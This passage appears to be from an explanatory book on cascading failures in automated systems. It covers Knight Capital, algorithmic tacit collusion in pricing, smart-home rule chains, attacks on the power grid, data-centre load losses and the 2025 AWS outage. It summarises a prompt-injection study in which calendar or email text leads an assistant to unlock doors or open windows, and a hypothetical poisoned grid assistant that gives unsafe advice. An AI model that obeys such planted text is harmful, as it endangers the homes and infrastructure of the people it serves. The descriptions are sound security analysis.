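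The Flash Crash involved programs from many firms, but on 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a fault in its own software. The firm handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router divided each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. An order for 1,000 shares might become ten orders for 100, and a counter stopped the program once it had bought all 1,000.

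The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years, to a function called Power Peg. Four steps turned it from unused code into a disaster:

| Date | What Knight did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers | None, because no orders used it |
| 2005 | Moved the counter elsewhere in the router and did not retest Power Peg | Power Peg could no longer tell when to stop, but remained unused |
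| From 27 July 2012 | Installed new code on seven of eight servers and reused Power Peg's old flag to activate it | None yet, because the trading programme that needed it had not opened |
| 1 August 2012 | Received customer orders carrying the flag | Seven servers ran the new code and the eighth ran Power Peg |

A flag is a setting that determines which function software runs. This one activated the new function on the seven updated servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth. Without a working counter, the eighth server kept sending child orders for shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not pass this information to the router.

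In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. The trades also moved market prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10 percent.

Knight had introduced the new code in stages, a few servers at a time. This probably gave little protection, because a staged rollout can reveal only faults that occur during the stages. The code's first real use came after the last stage, when the trading programme it served opened on 1 August.

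Starting at about 8:01 a.m. that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After trading began at 9:30 a.m., senior employees saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders.

The engineers then removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Going back to the previous version is a common response to a bad update, but here the previous version contained Power Peg. Incoming orders then activated it on those servers too.

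This was a latent defect. Testing Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed it, deleting the old code would have removed it, and a second technician could have noticed the missed server. The installation mistake led to millions of trades because it interacted with the reused flag. A new flag would probably also have prevented the loss, since the eighth server would have had no instruction to run Power Peg.

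The Knight failure did not involve AI. The evidence about it is unusually detailed because one firm owned the whole system and a regulator examined it. Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013).

### Programs that learn what to charge

People wrote the rules behind all three failures and could read them afterwards. A pricing program can instead learn from its sales which prices earn the most. Competing programs that learn this way may settle on high prices without being told to, which economists call *tacit collusion*.

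Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs each shop $5. Each can charge $10 or $8, and 100 customers a day buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match.

| Prices | First shop's daily profit | Second shop's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $10 | $250 | $250 |
| First charges $8, second charges $10 | $300 | $0 |
| Both charge $8 | $150 | $150 |

A program that considers only today's profit will always choose $8, because that earns more whatever the other shop charges. But if each program responds to a price cut by charging $8 from the next day on, a shop that cuts its price gains $50 once and loses $100 every day afterwards. A program then does better to stay at $10 if it counts a dollar earned tomorrow as worth more than a third of a dollar earned today. When both stay at $10, customers pay $200 a day more in total than if both charged $8, even though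 the shops have never communicated.

Faster reactions make high prices easier to sustain. If the second shop took a week to respond to a price cut, the first would gain $350 before losing anything. When programs check prices every few minutes, a cut gains almost nothing. This danger differs from that of speed in the Flash Crash, because here tight coupling keeps prices stable at a level that harms customers.

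Real markets are more complicated than this example, with more sellers, changing costs and new competitors. If five shops shared the same customers, a program would cut its price unless it valued tomorrow's dollar at 83 cents or more. That threshold is easy to meet when the wait is only a day, so having more sellers does not rule out high prices. But it makes them harder for programs to learn, because one shop that keeps experimenting can disrupt the other four.

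Learning by trial and error is also slow. A program that has ten possible prices and remembers both shops' last prices has to compare ten choices in each of 100 situations. Trying every choice once would take 1,000 days at one price a day, and the other program would be changing its behaviour during that time. A developer could shorten this by first training the program in a simulated market, but what it learned would then depend on how realistic the simulation was. A program built on a language model might need less practice, because its training text probably includes a lot about pricing and competition.

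The shops' programs might not need to learn retaliation if both shops bought their pricing from one supplier whose model aimed to maximise their combined profit. The model would only have to learn that the pair earns $500 a day charging $10 and $300 a day charging $8. An investigator could then examine the supplier and its instructions. With two separate programs, high prices alone would prove little, because rising costs can also cause them. Better evidence would be how one shop responded when the other cut its price, and whether that response made sense for any reason except punishing the cut.

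These scenarios show that high prices can last once programs respond to each other in this way, but they don't show how often real programs would learn to do so.

AI agents that shop for customers could reduce the harm from pricing programs or add to it. Agents that compare every seller would make a price cut more rewarding, because more customers would notice it. But they could also remove the human judgment that kept the textbook loop harmless. An agent told to buy a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, with no spending limit, might have ordered one at the inflated price.

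## Device rules and AI assistants in the home

The trading programs affected each other through prices and orders, which left records that investigators could read. Devices in a home can also affect each other through warm air, light and sound, so one device can set off another without sending it a message.

Home automation most often uses *trigger-action rules*, which have the form "if this happens, do that", such as "if the temperature exceeds 28 degrees, open the window". The trigger is an event that a device or online service can report, and the action is a command to another device or service. Some platforms also allow a condition, such as "only when I'm at home". Samsung's SmartThings runs these rules on household devices, while the web service IFTTT (short for "if this, then that") also connects devices to email, calendars and social media. People can publish their rules for others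 to install, so a household may be running rules that several strangers wrote without seeing each other's work.

### How rules chain

Two rules form a chain when the action of one triggers the other. The link can be a software event. If one rule unlocks the door when a sensor detects movement, and another sends a text message whenever the door unlocks, movement will also cause a message to be sent. The link can also be physical. Turning off a fan lets a room warm up, which may trigger a rule about temperature.

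A program can find many software chains by matching the names of events, but physical chains are harder to find. A smart plug reports whether it is on or off, but only the household knows if it powers a fan, a heater or a lamp. Physical chains also depend on the temperatures the owner has entered and on where the devices are, since a heater is unlikely to affect a sensor in another room.

Suppose a family installs three rules over the course of a year:

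1. At sunset, if nobody is home, turn on the living-room lamp. This makes the house look occupied.
2. When the living-room lamp turns on, turn on the heater. The family usually switches on the lamp when they come home.
3. If the living room is warmer than 28 °C, open the window. The family added this rule in summer.

One evening, while the family is out, rule 1 turns on the lamp to deter burglars. This triggers rule 2 through a software event, and the heater then warms the room until rule 3 opens the window. Each rule has worked correctly, but together they have left a window open in an empty house. If any one of the rules had been missing, the window would have stayed shut.

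Whether this happens depends on the weather. Suppose the heater gives off 1,500 watts and the room loses 75 watts for every degree that it is warmer than the air outside. The room stops warming when the two are equal, at 1,500 ÷ 75 = 20 degrees above the outdoor temperature. When it is 5 °C outside, the room levels off at 25 °C and the window stays shut. When it is 12 °C outside, the room warms toward 32 °C, and the window opens when it reaches 28 °C. If the room starts at 18 °C, the gap to its final temperature must first shrink from 14 degrees to 4. With a time constant of one hour, which is plausible for a small room, that takes ln(14 ÷ 4) hours, or about 75 minutes. A family that tried out the rules in January would see nothing wrong until a mild evening, when the window would open for the first time.

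The chain is loosely coupled because anyone at home would have over an hour to notice the heat, but in this case nobody is home.

An obvious repair is to let rule 3 open the window only when someone is home. *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* (Ding and Hu, 2018) recommends this kind of check. The check can fail, though, because it makes the window depend on one more sensor, which another device could also set off. In an example from *IOTSAFE* (Ding, Hu and Cheng, 2021), a rule marks the home as occupied whenever a sensor detects movement, and a robot vacuum cleaner starts while everyone is out. The vacuum's movement satisfies the check and the window opens.

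### Measuring unsafe rules

Three studies tried to measure how common such problems are, but they counted different things. *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) examined rules that IFTTT users had published by May 2016. Ding and Hu examined 185 official SmartThings apps, 135 of which contained rules they could use. *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Wang, Datta and colleagues, 2019) used a program called iRuler to test 315,393 published IFTTT rules.

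| Study | What it counted | What made something unsafe | Result | Check for false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surbatovich and colleagues | 19,323 single rules | Private information could reach more people, or a less trusted source could control an action | 49.9% unsafe, 37.0% definitely so | Over a third of 200 unsafe rules looked harmless |
| Ding and Hu | 162 chains between apps | The chain was unlike anything a single app did | 48 chains risky | The researchers upheld 37 |
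| Wang and colleagues | Invented households' sets of rules | The set contained a loop, conflict, reversal or duplicate | 66% of sets faulty | None for whole sets, only for the links between rules |

Surbatovich and colleagues found that half of IFTTT rules were unsafe, but they assessed each rule on its own, so we can infer little from the finding about interactions. They labelled every trigger and action by who could observe it and who could cause it. A rule that publishes every photo from a phone was unsafe because it exposes private information. A rule that sets the phone's wallpaper to the most popular picture on a public forum was unsafe because strangers can choose the picture. The most common violation was usually benign and gave a reputable source, such as a newspaper's website, some control over the user's devices or accounts. In the hand-checked sample, about a tenth of the unsafe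 rules could increase the risk of physical harm, which suggests that about 5 percent of all the rules could.

To study chains, the team had to guess which rules people used together, because IFTTT keeps that information private. They drew sets of rules at random, giving popular rules a better chance, and repeated each kind of draw 500 times. Sets of 20 rules contained 0.3 chains on average. Sets of 30 contained 1.2 or 1.7, depending on the selection method, and more than half of the chains included an unsafe rule. These averages are probably too high, since the team assumed that any switched plug could change the temperature.

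Ding and Hu studied interactions, but they defined "risky" by how unusual a chain is. Their software represented each chain as a list of numbers, one for each physical quantity or shared setting involved, and calculated its distance from the behaviour of single apps. This method can flag unusual but harmless chains and miss dangerous ones that resemble normal behaviour. When Ding and Hu examined the 48 flagged chains by hand, they judged 11 (23 percent) to be false alarms, mostly because an app's description did not say what its switch controlled. The hand check does not show how many of the 114 chains that the software passed were dangerous.

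The 66 percent from Wang and colleagues includes duplicates, in which two rules cause the same action. Duplicates were the most common fault and are often merely redundant, although a repeated payment could do harm. In a separate analysis, the team treated all the rules one author had published as one household's rules. Excluding duplicates, about one in five authors with at least ten rules had a fault in them. One loop the team found resembles the two booksellers' price spiral. One rule phoned the user whenever a new appointment appeared in the calendar, and another added an appointment whenever the user missed a call, so each missed call would lead to another call.

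iRuler had to infer from short descriptions which actions could set off which triggers. The team compared its inferences with their own reading of the descriptions. The version that missed the fewest links still missed 9 percent of them, and it also reported a link for 22 percent of the pairs that had none. Pairs without a link are much more common, so false links may be a large share of those it reported. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the faults may be absent from real homes.

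Their figures also suggest that physical chains are less common than software chains on IFTTT. About 65 percent of the rules could set off another rule through software, but only 3 percent could through the physical surroundings. The physical share may be higher on a platform such as SmartThings, which mainly controls household devices.

### Tests with real devices and real users

Ding and Hu built two scenarios from their flagged chains and ran them on real devices. In one, an app turned on a heater, and after about 35 minutes another app opened a window. In the other, a toaster that ran for 16 minutes set off a smoke detector, and a fire-safety app unlocked the door. The toaster scenario needed a malicious app to start it, so only the heater scenario was purely an interaction fault. The rest of the 37 upheld chains are supported only by an analysis of code and descriptions, which is closer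 to a simulation than to an experiment. Neither of the IFTTT studies confirmed its headline figure on physical devices.

When Ding and colleagues operated the devices in a three-room home, they found that only 39 of 130 potential physical interactions were real. The proportion would differ in a house with another layout, but it shows how much an analysis that ignores walls and distances can overstate the problem. Such an analysis can also miss real interactions. For example, a robot vacuum will set off motion sensors, but the description of its app covers cleaning and does not mention this effect.

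Timing also causes faults. In one example from Ding and colleagues, a safety rule turned off a heater at 82 °F (28 °C), but the room still reached 85 °F and stayed there for about half an hour. Some household sensors report the temperature only once every 8 to 60 minutes, so a rule may also act late. Yu and Liu (2021) accounted for delays and simultaneous rules and found nine new types of harmful interaction, which they reproduced on two commercial platforms. Their results show that these faults are possible, but not how often they occur in homes.

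The best evidence about ordinary users comes from *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues, 2020), by a team that included several of the researchers behind the 49.9 percent figure. They collected 732 rules from 28 people and found that significantly fewer posed a realistic risk than the earlier work had suggested. The participants were mostly unconcerned, even after the researchers explained the possible harms. The study also found risks that the earlier method had missed, such as rules that monitor other people in the home. Because it had only 28 participants and focused on privacy and outside control, it doesn't establish how often harmful physical chains occur.

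### When a language model writes the rules

When Surbatovich and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers were already building programs that turned plain-English requests into IFTTT rules. A language model can also write these rules for someone who never looks at them. Each rule is still fixed, and the owner or a checking program can read it before it runs, so the methods of the three studies still apply.

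A model could also prevent faults. If it has all three of the family's rules when they ask for the third, it can warn them that the lamp will start the heater. But it would need information on what each plug powers, which room each device is in and how warm the heater can make the room. Without this information, it would have the same problem that caused most of Ding and Hu's false alarms.

The model may also leave out part of the request. The hypothetical request "Open the window if it gets too hot while I'm home" contains a trigger (the heat) and a condition (the owner being home). A rule that omits the condition will still work whenever the owner tests it, because the owner has to be home to watch. A successful trial is therefore poor evidence that the model understood.

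If rules become easier to write, people will probably have more of them. The sets of 20 rules that Surbatovich and colleagues drew had an average of 0.3 chains, and the sets of 40 had 2.0. The larger sets also contained more of the most popular rules, so size may not explain the whole increase. But the number of chains should still grow faster than the number of rules, because 40 rules form about four times as many pairs as 20.

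A test of a model's conflict detection should count false warnings as well as the conflicts detected. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 new rules would create a harmful chain, and a model flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the harmless ones. It will give 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones. An owner who finds that about two-thirds of the warnings are wrong may start to ignore them all.

### When an assistant controls the devices

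An AI assistant that operates devices directly does not need a rule for every situation. If the family asked it to keep the living room comfortable, it could turn off the heater when the room got too hot, which is better than opening the window. But nobody can list the assistant's triggers and actions in advance. The three studies all started from such a list, so their rates of unsafe rules cannot be applied to assistants.

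An assistant may have information about only part of what is happening in the home. According to Zeng and Du, earlier research on conflicts between devices covered automation apps but left out voice commands, phone apps and people operating devices by hand. They add that homes increasingly use several platforms, each of which monitors only some of the devices and may issue commands that conflict with another's. The column in Communications of the ACM describes a similar problem in which two voice assistants may respond at the same time, leaving it unclear which is in charge. If one assistant opens a window for fresh air and another closes it to save heat, they could keep reversing each other's actions, much as the mobile-network programs did.

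Assistants also change who can control devices in a home. If a rule responds to incoming email, a stranger can trigger only the action written in that rule. If an assistant reads email, calendar invitations and shared files, and also controls 20 devices, each of those three types of text could affect any of the devices. That creates 60 possible routes from outside text to a device, without anyone having to write a rule.

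*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) examines attacks on assistants built on language models, including Google's Gemini. An outsider puts text in a calendar invitation or email, and the assistant can treat it as an instruction when processing it. The attacker's aim may be to unlock doors or open windows so that someone can enter the home. The paper's full title describes the attacks as "practical and dangerous" against assistants already in public use. The attacks require the victim to check upcoming meetings or emails, and some calendar settings keep a stranger's invitation from being added automatically.

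This vulnerability comes partly from combining three features that work as their designers intended. The calendar accepts invitations from other people, the assistant reads the calendar, and the lock responds to the assistant. But the assistant itself is also flawed, because it mistakes text it is reading for an instruction from its owner. An ordinary calendar program would only display the words "open the window". This fault therefore requires AI, whereas the family's three rules could open the window without it.

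A confirmation step would help, as with the talking self-driving car, but in the family's house it would have to apply to every command to open the window, whichever program sends it. For convenience, an assistant might ask before opening a window or unlocking a door but turn on lamps and heaters without asking. If only the assistant asked for confirmation, an instruction to turn on the heater would need none, and rule 3 would then open the window without going through the assistant.

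## Connected appliances, data centres and the power grid

When the family's heater switches on by mistake, it adds 1,500 watts to demand on the power grid, far too little for a grid operator to notice. If 400,000 such heaters switched on in the same second, they would add 600 million watts, about the output of a medium-sized power station.

Grids store little of the electricity they carry, so generators must match what customers use from second to second. Large generators spin in step, producing alternating current at a frequency of 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. They slow down when demand exceeds supply and speed up when supply exceeds demand, and the frequency changes with them. Automatic controls correct small differences within seconds. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, must also stay close to its normal level. When frequency or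 voltage leaves its limits, protective devices called relays disconnect generators, lines or customers' equipment to prevent damage. But disconnecting a generator removes supply, and disconnecting a customer removes demand that was holding the voltage down, so a relay that protects one machine can push others beyond their limits and start a cascade of disconnections.

### Hijacked appliances

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulates an attacker who switches on many internet-connected air conditioners, water heaters and ovens at once. It assumes the attacker already controls the appliances. A large jump in demand can lower the grid's frequency until generators disconnect. A smaller jump may barely affect the frequency but still overload power lines, because physical laws determine how electricity spreads over the lines and operators can't simply route it elsewhere. When a relay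 disconnects an overloaded line, the current moves to other lines and may overload those too.

The team tested the frequency effect on a simplified model of the western North American grid with nine connection points. To study line overloads, they used data on the Polish grid at its summer peaks in 2004 and 2008. A 1 percent rise in demand caused most of the 2008 grid to collapse but cut nobody off in the 2004 grid, possibly because fewer lines were heavily loaded in 2004.

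A year later, *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) tested the same demand changes on a model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points. The model included protections that the earlier study had left out, and none of the attacks caused a general blackout.

| Study | Grid model and its demand | Change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Outcome |
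|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues | Nine points, 315 megawatts (MW) | +30% | 90,000 | All generators disconnect within 10 seconds |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland 2004, 18,000 MW | +1% | 180,000 | One line fails, no outage |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland 2004, 18,000 MW | +10% | 1.8 million | 11 lines fail, 46% of demand loses power |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland 2008, 21,000 MW | +1% | 210,000 | 263 lines fail, 86% of demand loses power |
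| Huang and colleagues | North American region, 82,000 MW | +1% | 820,000 | No protection needs to act |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region, 82,000 MW | +10% | 8.2 million | Protections cut off 5% of demand |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region, 82,000 MW | +30% | over 24 million | Protections cut off up to 25% of demand, and regions drift apart in frequency |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region, 82,000 MW | −30% | over 24 million | 25% of generation disconnects, then the frequency recovers |

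The frequency result depends most on the assumption of automatic *load shedding*, which cuts off preselected customers when the frequency falls, so that generators can stay connected. In Huang and colleagues' settings, it removes 5 percent of demand at 59.3 hertz, 15 percent at 58.9 and 25 percent at 58.3, while generators disconnect after two seconds at 58 hertz. To isolate its effect, Huang and colleagues raised demand by 15 percent on the nine-point model that Soltan and colleagues had used. Every generator disconnected without load shedding, but with it the model cut off 15 percent of demand and recovered.

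The reason the Polish grid collapsed and the North American one did not is less certain. Soltan and colleagues' model removed a line as soon as its load exceeded its rated capacity, whereas Huang and colleagues used relays that take time to act. If a line with limit L carries current I, the relay disconnects it after 0.007 ÷ ((I ÷ 2L)^0.02 − 1) seconds, which is about 0.9 seconds at three times the limit and 3.7 seconds at 2.2 times. At twice the limit or less, the relay never acts. Real lines can carry an overload for a while, so the earlier model disconnected them too soon. Huang and colleagues' model may leave them connected too long, because overloaded lines heat up and sag, and the team acknowledges that a sagging line may fail because of vegetation.

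They did not run their relays on the Polish data, so the condition of the two grids may also explain part of the difference. They suspect that the Polish model broke the *N−1 criterion*, a rule that a grid must keep working after losing any single component. Texas, for example, keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve in case it loses two nuclear units at once, while 1 percent of its peak demand is only about 700 MW. But Soltan and colleagues had pointed out that extra demand across a whole grid loads the lines differently from the loss of one power station, so a grid that is ready for one may not be ready for the other.

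The later study is better evidence about a well-run grid, although outsiders can't check it because the grid's identity and layout are confidential. It also assumes that every protective device works and that the hijacked appliances are evenly distributed. In one test, an attacker who first raised demand and then cut it pushed the frequency to 61.7 hertz. Huang and colleagues report that no generator disconnected immediately, because the threshold for immediate disconnection is 61.8 hertz, but the study's settings also allow generators to stay connected for only 30 seconds above 61.6 hertz.

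Both studies simulate a vulnerability, and neither attack requires AI. The number of appliances needed is a serious obstacle. Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, had about 600,000 members worldwide, while a 10 percent attack on the grid in Huang and colleagues' study would take 8.2 million air conditioners in one region. Operators could also prepare for smaller attacks. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* describes ways to set generators' output in advance so that a sudden change in demand does not immediately overload any line.

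### Data centres that count voltage dips

Large, sudden changes in demand have since happened without an attacker. On the evening of 10 July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia stopped drawing about 1,500 MW from the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, attributed most of the loss to an interaction between two automatic systems. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* gives the sequence of events in milliseconds.

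One system controlled a power line. A lightning arrester, which protects the line from surges, failed and caused a permanent short circuit, so relays disconnected the line. Many short circuits are brief, so the controls at each end automatically try to reconnect the line in case the fault has cleared. This time the short circuit was still there at each attempt. The voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal six times in 82 seconds, for less than a tenth of a second each time.

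The other system was inside the data centres. Backup batteries take over during a voltage dip and usually return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But in some data centres, a controller also counts the dips and, typically after three within a minute, moves the load to backup power until a person switches it back. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this approach "3 strikes you're out". It makes sense for a single building, because repeated dips may be a sign of a longer outage and the batteries last only long enough to start a generator.

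| Seconds after the first dip | Cause of the dip |
|---|---|
| 0 | The arrester fails |
| 0.5 | Both ends reconnect the line |
| 15.9 | One end tries again |
| 21.3 | The other end tries again |
| 76.2 | The first end makes its last attempt |
| 81.7 | The other end makes its last attempt |

About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours. If every attempt after the first had come 45 seconds later, no three dips would have fallen within the same minute, and a counter with the typical settings would not have triggered. The margin would have been less than half a second, because the third and fifth dips were 60.4 seconds apart.

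The loss did little harm. The frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz, and operators brought the voltage down after it reached 7 percent above normal. This was an observed failure and a nearly pure interaction fault. The only broken part was the arrester, and both systems were designed to cope with faults like that. Even if some of the data centres were running AI models, the relays and counters that caused the loss followed fixed rules.

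#### A larger loss in July 2026

According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other states, the same area lost about 1,500 MW of demand again on 17 February 2025. On 22 July 2026 it lost about 3,800 MW, nearly 4 percent of PJM's total and the largest such event in PJM's history. A mechanical failure took a line out of service at 7:56 a.m., and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which made data centres drawing another 1,099 MW switch too. The two figures total more than 3,800 MW, perhaps because some of the load returned in between. PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes.

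The second wave makes this event more worrying than the one in 2024 because some data centres were reacting to the effects of other data centres' protection systems. The failure had become a cascade, although it stopped after one step.

The industry disagrees about what went wrong. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, considers the data centres too sensitive, because relays had cleared the fault normally. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in a personal capacity, argues that no individual setting was wrong, but nobody had coordinated the settings with each other or with the grid. Companies had also copied designs from site to site, so their equipment reacted the same way. Savalia wants data centres to abandon the counters and utilities to publish the timing of their reconnection attempts.

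Savalia's explanation fits the 2024 event well. It is less clear that the counters mattered in 2026, because PJM mentions a single fault and no series of dips in its preliminary account. If that account is complete, removing the counters would not have prevented the first wave.

Grid operators can't easily predict the next event because they don't have the data centres' settings. NERC assessed data centres with a total demand of 33,282 MW, and grid models could not predict how 77 percent of that load would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. NERC (2026) has also reviewed similar drops in demand at cryptocurrency mines.

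Regulators are beginning to set rules for large electricity users. On 1 August 2026, Texas began requiring them to stay connected through brief disturbances. In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to propose mandatory standards for data centres and cryptocurrency mines by the end of the year, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. PJM expects the first set to leave out minimum requirements for staying connected, which should follow in 2027. NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

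Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported in October that the draft standards applied only to sites of 50 MW or more. Thirty sites of 49 MW each could therefore drop nearly 1,500 MW of load without the standards applying to any of them.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

High voltage also played a central part in the blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, but there it disconnected generators instead of customers. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel, which concluded that many factors had combined to cause the blackout. They included oscillations, differences in how voltage was regulated, rapid reductions in power stations' output, and gaps in the control of voltage and *reactive power*, the energy that moves back and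 forth on the grid without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

High voltage can create a feedback loop on a power grid. Some generators hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. If one disconnects because the voltage is too high, the voltage rises further and may disconnect the next. In the 2025 Iberian blackout, the final cascade took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula*. The panel considered the grid's inability to control high voltage a key factor in what it called a "perfect storm", as The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports.

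The simulations are also less reassuring about a collapse of this kind. Load shedding rescued Huang and colleagues' model from a power shortage, but it is the wrong remedy when a grid's main problem is high voltage, because cutting off customers tends to raise the voltage, as the Virginia events showed.

ENTSO-E does not list a software failure, a cyberattack or an AI system among the causes of the blackout. Automatic equipment was still central to it, because that equipment disconnected the generators. Digital Substation includes protection settings among the root causes, along with voltage control and operators' poor view of small generators. The panel did not blame any single technology, although the blackout had raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy.

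Investigators could not fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the blackout. Digital Substation attributes this to a shortage of sensors that take synchronised measurements across the grid. The evidence that generators disconnected as the voltage rose is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much the oscillations contributed.

### Solar inverters

A solar panel's inverter converts its output into the alternating current that the grid uses, and disconnects when the voltage or frequency leaves set limits. The investigation into the Iberian blackout found that small solar installations were sensitive to high voltage even when the voltage on the main transmission lines was acceptable, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. An inverter responds to the voltage at its own connection, which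 can differ from the voltage the grid operator measures on the main lines.

PJM had found a related problem years earlier, when many wind and solar inverters were set to disconnect during minor disturbances. It approved voluntary guidelines in 2019, and Savalia notes that mandatory standards eventually followed. Such a setting resembles a latent defect that matters only once thousands of inverters share it and can disconnect together.

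These flaws are in the settings and do not give an attacker any control. An internet-connected inverter could also have a vulnerability that lets an outsider switch it off, which would remove supply much as hijacked heaters add demand. In full sun, 42,000 home inverters of 5 kW each would supply 210 MW, the amount by which demand rose in the 2008 Polish simulation. But it would take 540,000 of them to match the 2,700 MW that Texas keeps in reserve, and the attack would not work at night. This attack is hypothetical, and the flawed settings are much better evidence of how inverters can destabilise a grid.

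### How much AI decides

Relays, counters and controllers with fixed limits triggered the fast responses in these events. AI currently affects the grid more through its electricity use than by triggering such responses, because its growth is creating more and larger data centres that may disconnect together.

In infrastructure such as power grids, AI mostly advises people. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) list its main uses as monitoring, predicting when equipment will need maintenance and supporting human decisions, though they do not measure what share of grid decisions AI makes. They describe its role in a crisis as more limited, because a crisis may be unlike anything in the training data. They consider full automation suitable, with safeguards, for tasks that are too fast for people, such as balancing supply and demand within milliseconds. European Union law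 classes AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them, but the law does not ban full automation.

Human oversight may not catch an AI assistant's bad advice. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical grid operator who uses an AI assistant to diagnose faults. An attacker corrupts one of the assistant's information sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and the operator, short of time, carries it out. Other automated tools then reuse the same false information. A grid on which AI agents trade and balance power among themselves is also hypothetical, but the loss of a gigawatt of demand in Virginia was a real event, caused by a rule that took effect at a count of three.

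## Three cloud outages, 2025 and 2026

Northern Virginia also has a large cluster of data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power, storage and software to other companies over the internet. In October 2025, a fault in AWS's software there disrupted customers for more than 14 hours. Cloudflare and Microsoft had major outages within the next 13 months. Thousands of organisations can depend on the same cloud provider, and the provider's internal services also depend on one another. In all three outages, automatic systems spread the fault before engineers had identified it.

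### Amazon, 19–20 October 2025

The outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that AWS sells to customers and uses to run many of its other services. A program that needs DynamoDB first looks up the service's name in the internet's Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can take the request. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records. Programs update them constantly because the right addresses change whenever AWS adds capacity or a machine breaks.

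AWS divided this job between two programs. The Planner monitors the machines that receive DynamoDB's traffic and periodically writes a new plan for sharing the traffic among them. The Enactor carries out the plan by updating DynamoDB's DNS records one at a time. AWS ran three independent copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centres so that updates would continue if one group failed.

Each Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but only once, before it started. That was enough as long as the work went quickly. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, one Enactor had to retry several of its updates and fell far behind. The table shows what followed, using invented plan numbers.

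| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in DynamoDB's main record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99, then starts | Idle | 99 |
| 2 | Retries its updates to other records | Picks up plan 110, which the Planner has since written | 99 |
| 3 | Still retrying | Applies plan 110 to every record | 110 |
| 4 | Reaches the main record and applies plan 100 | Starts deleting plans much older than 110 | 100 |
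| 5 | Continues | Deletes plan 100 | None |

By step 4, the slow Enactor's check was out of date. When it checked, plan 100 was newer than the plan in use. The fast Enactor then installed plan 110, and the slow one overwrote that with plan 100 without checking again. The clean-up worked as designed and deleted plan 100 because it was many generations old. The designers had not allowed for such an old plan being in use.

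Engineers call this a *race condition*, a defect that does harm only when two programs act in a particular order. If the slow Enactor had reached the main record first, plan 110 would have replaced plan 100 and DynamoDB would have kept working.

The deletion removed every address from the main record at 11:48 p.m. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped all the Enactors from applying later plans, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. The extra Enactors were meant to make the system more reliable, but this fault was a race between Enactors and could not have occurred with only one.

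AWS calls the race condition a latent defect. A careful reader of the code could have seen that a one-time check might go out of date. Finding the defect by testing would have been harder, because the test would have had to delay one Enactor for an unusually long time, then let it write to the main record just as another began its clean-up. The error in AT&T's switches in 1990 also had no effect until two events happened close together.

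#### How the fault spread

Engineers identified the DNS problem at 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. The disruption continued until 2:20 p.m. because other services could not recover on their own. The original fault was present for only 18 percent of the outage.

The first of these was EC2, which rents out virtual computers. Its management programs hold a "lease" on each physical server and keep it active by checking the server's state every few minutes. These checks need DynamoDB, so they failed and the leases gradually expired. Virtual computers that were already running were unaffected, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on servers without an active lease.

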